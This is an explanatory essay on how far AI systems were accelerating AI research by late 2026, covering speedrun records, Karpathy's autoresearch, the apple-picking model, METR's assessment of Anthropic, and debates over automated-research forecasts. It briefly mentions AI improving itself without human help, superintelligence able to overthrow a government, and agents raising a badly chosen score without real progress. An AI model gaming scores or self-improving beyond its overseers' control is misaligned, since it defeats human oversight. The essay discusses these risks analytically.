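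A model can do well at some stages of research without being able to do the whole job. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give "not yet" as the short answer to whether the models could automate Epoch.

Eight times as much code also doesn't mean eight times as much research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it implies researchers more than doubled their output. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code, as a comment under Kwa's post points out. An eightfold increase in code contradicts these assumptions, unless much of the code is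 wasted.

Researchers can probably replace some of their other work with code, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one. Under a standard assumption in economics, output grows with the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If the new code is twice as long as the old for the same function, output only doubles. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

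### Where the gains came from in one contest

A public contest keeps a detailed record of one kind of progress. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a network to match a fixed score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as quickly as possible on the same hardware. By April 2026, 77 records since May 2024 had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, looked at what kind of idea lay behind some of them:

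| Change | Where it came from | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU² and QK-norm, two changes to the network | Known techniques | 32% |
| FlexAttention, a faster routine for one part of the network | Existing software | 30% |
| Muon | New research by people | 21% |
| U-Net skip connections | A 2015 design for analyzing images | 8% |
| A newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training | Upgrade | 8% |
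| Faster library calls in place of Python loops | AI system from Hiverge | about 1.2% |
| Two chip operations combined into one | AI system called Locus | about 0.9% |

Muon, from October 2024, is the clearest case of a new idea. It is an optimizer, a rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. With ordinary optimizers, a few strong patterns tend to dominate each change. Muon evens out the change so that weaker patterns count too. It does this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, an old procedure that uses only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

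The skip connections let later layers of the network use the output of earlier ones directly. Someone took them from computer vision and applied them to a language model. This is close to the kind of connection Patel asked about in 2023, but that person was already looking for ways to speed up training.

Each percentage in the table applies to a time that earlier records had already reduced, so the percentages combine by multiplication. Going from 45 minutes to 1.4 takes about 15 improvements the size of Muon. The two largest borrowed techniques together equaled about three improvements of that size, and the two AI changes equaled about a tenth of one. In this contest, borrowing known techniques helped more than Muon, the best new idea, and AI had added very little by April.

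The comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, though, because they arrived after people had found the easy gains. Cutting 1% from a 1.4-minute run saves less than a second. An agent that had started from the code of May 2024 might well have tried the known techniques that saved about a third each. The contest also reveals little about the value of computing power, since everyone uses the same chips.

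Large gains don't always require new ideas. AlgoTune tests whether agents can speed up numerical programs. In one of the largest improvements, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library.

### Seven hundred changes in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for about five minutes on one chip and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or around 0.6% each on average.

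These changes improved nanochat, Karpathy's training system, and he hadn't found them by hand. Most were adjustments, such as new values for the optimizer's constants. He called them "real" but not yet groundbreaking research, and found agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas. Changing the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights, helped in some cases. That gain was probably luck, because there is no reason to expect a seed that suits one network to suit another.

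A 3% success rate was acceptable only because each test took about five minutes on one chip. The 680 or so changes that didn't help used about 57 hours in total. If each test had needed a month of training on thousands of chips, running them all would have been too expensive.

Karpathy's run and the speedrun figures predate the strongest models of the autumn. Those models are much better at this kind of work, but their stronger attempts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests still mostly combined published methods.

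### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty treat the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but reach only the lower ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ·exp(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1−λ)·exp(−rH·xH),

where λ is the share that agents can reach, xH and xA are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and rH and rA are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

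Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast for the money, with rA = 1 and rH = 0.1:

| Units spent | Apples left, agents alone | Apples left, humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% |
| 3 | 43% | 74% |
| 9.2 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% |

Agents are far ahead at first but get stuck at 40%, and people overtake them after about 9.2 units of spending. It is cheapest to start with agents and switch to people once the next unit spent on either would find the same number of apples. Setting the two returns equal gives

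xA = (1/rA)·ln[λ(rA − rH) / ((1−λ)·rH)] = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6.

At that point 44% of the apples are left. If people then use the remaining 6.6 units of a 9.2-unit budget, 23% are left, whereas agents alone or people alone would have left 40%.

People would have needed to spend about 8.1 units to get down to 44%, so the agents saved a lot of money. But this saving happens only once, because another 2.6 units spent on the same agents would pick only about 4% of the tree. People still find about a tenth of the remaining apples for each unit spent, as before. A better model that could reach 80% of the tree would bring a second sudden drop, to nearly 20% remaining. Economists' usual models of automated research instead predict that better AI makes progress permanently faster.

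Cunningham and Shetty very loosely estimate the value of such a jump in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Running the agent twice doesn't double that value.

When AI agents do AI research, their discoveries help build the next generation of agents. Suppose a new generation can make slightly harder discoveries than the last, by a margin d. It makes f·d extra discoveries, where f is the number available per unit of difficulty at that level. These raise the difficulty the following generation can handle by β·f·d, where β is the gain per discovery. If β·f is 0.8, each gain is smaller than the one before, and the gains add up to five times the first. If β·f is 1.25, each gain is larger than the last, and agents keep improving without human help until they reach a level of difficulty where discoveries are scarcer. So self-improvement requires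 a large supply of easy ideas, but not necessarily rare ones.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice: AI makes people faster as well as replacing them, researchers can direct their search to promising branches, and experiments need scarce chips. It also treats the tree as fixed, although a new idea like Muon creates new settings to tune and so puts more apples within agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this effect but leave it out of the model.

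The model also defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so it can't predict which improvements those are. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has mostly high apples, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at full scale. Better prompts and scaffolds are probably lower, since developers can test them easily. Their evidence that agents had limited reach included Terence Tao's remark that AI was solving the easiest Erdős problems. Seven months after they published, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so an agent's reach can rise very quickly, at least where a computer can check the result.

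### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a working laboratory comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's records on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

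METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

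Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. Going from 1.2 to 2 means each improvement takes 40% less time with AI than without it.

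Such a large saving is easier to explain if coding, testing and tuning take up much of the time in AI research than if most of that time goes into waiting for a rare idea. But the index measures only how good the models became, so it doesn't show whether AI helped by writing code or by suggesting what to try.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', which would make the comparison less informative.

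Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued this.

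Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models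 had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Google DeepMind's report

In October, Google DeepMind had reached a very different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about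 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

Both reports may be right. Google's researchers may have had weaker tools for much of the year. On Epoch's index, Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was the closest Gemini had come to the leaders since February. The 88% figure suggests another reason. If a person has to take part in nearly every change, that person's time limits the pace, however quickly a model writes the code.

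The two findings are also closer than they look. The companies use different indexes, and the low end of METR's range, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend. A single model above the trend, like Argon, can't show whether the pace has changed, because that takes several in a row.

Google's finding may also have gone out of date quickly. On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October report, which looked for faster progress across the whole process. But the company had released several more models by then, and the October finding may not apply to them.

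### How far engineering can go

People who think engineering is enough can point out that small gains add up quickly. About 23 improvements of 1% match the gain from Muon, and Karpathy's agent found 20 smaller ones in two days on a single chip. AlphaEvolve had already sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. Because models have read so much, they should also be good at finding published techniques that nobody has yet applied to a given system. Such imports were the largest gains in the table of speedrun records. On this view, a company can start with an AI good enough at engineering to help build a better model, which may then have the rare ideas.

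The opposing view is that tuning works only on what someone has already invented. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and nobody would have arrived at it by adjusting the constants of earlier networks. RLVR likewise gave developers a new stage of training to improve. If most progress comes from the small gains that follow such inventions, agents will speed up research until those gains run out, and then people will have to come up with the next invention. The doubling at Anthropic could be a series of separate jumps, each made when a new model found the improvements within its reach. The jumps would have come close together because the company released new models so often.

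For now, METR's figures favor the engineering view. Progress seems to have sped up a great deal at one company, without any sign that models were inventing anything as important as the transformer. The figures don't show how long this can last, because we can't distinguish a large supply of easy improvements from an endless one until improvements become harder to find.

The argument for rare ideas also depends on models being unable to have them, which the mathematical results of 2026 make harder to believe. Reducing a network's training time is an already posed problem with a quick score, much like those AI has been solving. Muon proved effective in a contest whose runs took about half an hour at the time, so a search by agents could in principle have found it. An idea that helps only in a very large model, or only after researchers have spent years developing it, is much harder to find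 this way, because agents would drop it when early tests showed no benefit.

We should know fairly soon whether agents can make discoveries like Muon. Other developers adopted Muon for models thousands of times larger than the one its inventors were training. If they do the same with an optimizer or network design that an agent came up with, agents will have done more than tuning.

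## Up to December 2026: What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

In the April 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, Patel drew two very different conclusions from the lack of discoveries. One suggests a long wait for AI that can do research by itself:

1. Models have memorized far more than any person has.
2. A mind with general intelligence and that much knowledge would make many discoveries.
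3. Models have made almost none.
4. So they lack general intelligence, and AI that can replace researchers is probably far away.

The other suggests that the wait will end abruptly:

1. Models have memorized far more than any person has.
2. A mind with general intelligence and that much knowledge would make many discoveries.
3. Companies will eventually build a model that has general intelligence as well as the knowledge.
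4. So that model will soon make discoveries that no person could.

These arguments are compatible, because one is about when the ability will arrive and the other is about what happens then. Both depend on the second premise, but Swanson's years of deliberate searching suggest that knowledge and intelligence don't produce discoveries as easily as that premise implies. The argument for a long wait also assumes that the missing ability is hard to add, which wasn't true in mathematics. Models made major mathematical discoveries in 2026 while they still couldn't do many ordinary office jobs, so the missing ability can't have been general intelligence.

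Patel argued that the difficulty of training models to make discoveries was a reason to expect a longer wait. Alexander replied that a problem can need decades of research and still be solved soon. He compared his team's forecast to a forecast of 2070 or 2100, except that the 50 to 70 years of progress leading up to that date all happen in 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo said the forecast might be too slow because it hardly accounted for the models' advantage in knowledge.

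### Coding first, research taste later

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) forecasts automated AI research through a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up its own research. In January 2027, its newest model is almost as good as the best people at designing and running experiments, but it has only as much research taste as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. By March, AI can do all the coding, but OpenBrain keeps its engineers because taste is harder to train, since feedback is slower and there is less data. The company uses the coding agents to build training tasks for taste, and by August AI can do the whole research job.

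In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that algorithms would improve five times as fast if the coding in AI research were automated, and 25 times as fast if all of the research were. Better algorithms make models more capable with the same computing power.

The fivefold figure is based on the assumption that coding becomes about 100 times faster. Experiments still take time to run, and people have to choose and interpret them. Most of the gain comes from using chips better, for example by giving all of them to the most urgent project or by catching mistakes before an experiment starts.

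To get the 25-fold figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips. Each hour of thinking then has a thirtieth of the usual computing power, which might cut progress per hour to 22% of normal, so research goes about 7 times as fast. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. They roughly halve the result because copies of one model share blind spots, which leaves 26. Another method gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

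The lack of original discoveries matters most for forecasts of the step from automating coding to automating research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that there is no gap between the two. Otherwise, they expect that closing the gap would take people about four years without AI's help, or roughly four months with it. They also give a 30% chance that closing it requires new science, perhaps because research can't be graded with automated tests, as code can. Even then, they guess that closing it would take about five years of human work. If it took 20 years of human work and AI sped this up tenfold, the gap would last two years.

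### The scenario's timing

The scenario's main milestones are in 2027, so nobody can test the fivefold and 25-fold guesses yet. The scenario also moves somewhat faster than its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 by publication, and the other authors' medians were later. Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

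At first, progress was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The speed-up of AI research was also behind the forecast.

That changed in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. METR also considered it plausible that the pace had risen by only 30%, in which case the speed-up from AI would be a factor of about 1.2.

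The size of the lead also depends on how one compares the figures. The 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from more computing power, while the scenario's multipliers cover only progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of the total. If AI sped up only that half, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7. OpenBrain's speed-up goes from double to triple around January 2027, so this rough conversion gives a lead of about two months.

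Forecasts have been more accurate about the order of events than about the dates. As predicted, models got good at coding and at running experiments that can be scored quickly before they got good at judging results or choosing questions.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little, and Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

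After METR's report, everyone on the team thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But their main model had forecast badly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. An error that large is a reason both to change the model's dates and to trust the new ones less. Several of the methods also rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

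Other forecasters moved the same way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

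### Patel's change of mind

On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Early in 2026 Patel would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The November essay by Patel explains why that changed:

1. AI is already speeding up AI research. At OpenAI, the heaviest-using tenth of researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. At Anthropic, Claude led over 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
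2. In mathematics, where answers can be checked, models went in about two years from struggling with high school contests to solving famous problems. They did it through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields.
3. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a proof without a new theory is of limited value to them. AI companies mostly want methods that work, so the same skill is worth more to them.
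4. Big advances in AI can come from connecting known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism at its center.
5. So AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and will then speed up progress so much that it matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

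The third step is the strongest because it explains why models that can't build theories might still transform AI research. The first is weaker because what researchers spend on agents doesn't show how much they discover. The transformer example supports both sides. Its parts were available, but a field of capable people took two years to put them together, which suggests that the right combination was hard to pick out beforehand.

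### The objections

On 24 November Patel answered several objections, including one from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the forecast described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as a video editor. The forecast depends only on AI research being one of the exceptions, because better AI research would then improve AI at everything else. That is a fair answer, but it means ordinary users' experience can't confirm the forecast until late in the process.

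Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure. An agent can raise a badly chosen score without making a model any better. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also argued that good methods work on tasks beyond those people tested them on. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

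Prediction of unseen text is hard to fake, but common words can dominate the average, as Amodei described in 2023. The physics test would measure discovery directly, though a model might fail it simply because so little text from before 1700 survives to train on.

Wu also thought Patel had overlooked how hard it is to produce good training data. Patel cited a study done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. The study answers only part of Wu's objection because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where somebody has to design both the tasks and the checkers.

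### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this a 10% to 20% chance, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps finding ways to get more from a fixed supply of chips and data, each improvement helps it find the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate all of AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

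Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Raising the probability that Kokotajlo is right from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely if he is right as if Erdil is. For 2027, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game on the Steam store, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

Two days later, in comments in The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not go as far as saying the process runs without people. Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI to help researchers, so the comments fit both of their views and don't settle the disagreement.

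In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. That would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models very different in nature. On this view, good ideas and the people who have them matter more as execution gets easier.

### Is AI research enough like mathematics?

Checking results is less reliable in AI research than in mathematics. Lean accepts a correct proof and rejects a wrong one, but a short test on a small model is only weak evidence of what will work on a large one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed changes would help a large model, and the small test passes nine of those and 5% of the rest. About 58 changes pass, and a company needs much more expensive tests to find the nine good ones. It can try many changes in one large run, but then it is harder to tell which ones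 helped.

Experiments also need chips, whereas the agents that proved theorems needed chips only to run the models. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the gain from researchers who work 30 times as fast depends heavily on how much having less computing power slows research. They estimate a sevenfold gain by assuming that someone with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at 40% of the usual speed. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 60%, which would give about a 14-fold gain. A figure of 20% would give about a threefold gain. Nobody has measured this effect well, and much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil depends on it.

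Some stages of AI research, such as making a network train faster, have goals that can be clearly scored. Deciding what kind of system to build next often has no clear score, and Jaffe and Sherburn's tests suggest that models do worse without one.

One reason AI research could speed up more than mathematics has is that a better training method can improve the next model, while a new theorem usually doesn't.

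### What each explanation implies

The explanations for why language models made few original discoveries lead to different forecasts. More than one explanation may be right, in which case the slowest part of the work limits how fast research proceeds.

| Explanation | Date and pace of automated AI research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't reward new findings | Soon and fast for work with a quick score, later for the rest | Models stay poor at a kind of research after long practice with a reliable score |
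| Models fail to combine stored facts | Little delay, since agents can write facts down, but fewer unexpected links between fields | Models get much better at combining facts silently but make no more unrequested connections |
| Models lack research taste | Coding soon, but people choose the questions for years and limit the speed-up | Agents choose research directions that pay off as often as those of the best researchers |
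| Models have no lasting learning | Short projects soon, long ones late, with a possible jump once someone solves the problem | Agents with fixed weights and good notes run year-long projects as well as people |
| Models can't do experiments | Soon, since AI experiments run on computers, but at a pace set by the supply of chips | Progress speeds up several times over with no more chips for experiments |
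| The comparison with people is unfair | No extra delay, because AI only has to match researchers who also miss most links | Models find far less than people given the same task, tools and time |
| Nobody asked, or kept asking | Soonest, because companies only have to spend more on models they already have | Models from 2023 and 2024 still find nothing with today's scaffolds and budgets |

Companies could run the last of these tests now, on old models they have kept. The test of research taste will take years, because nobody can tell whether a research direction leads to useful results until people or agents have followed it.
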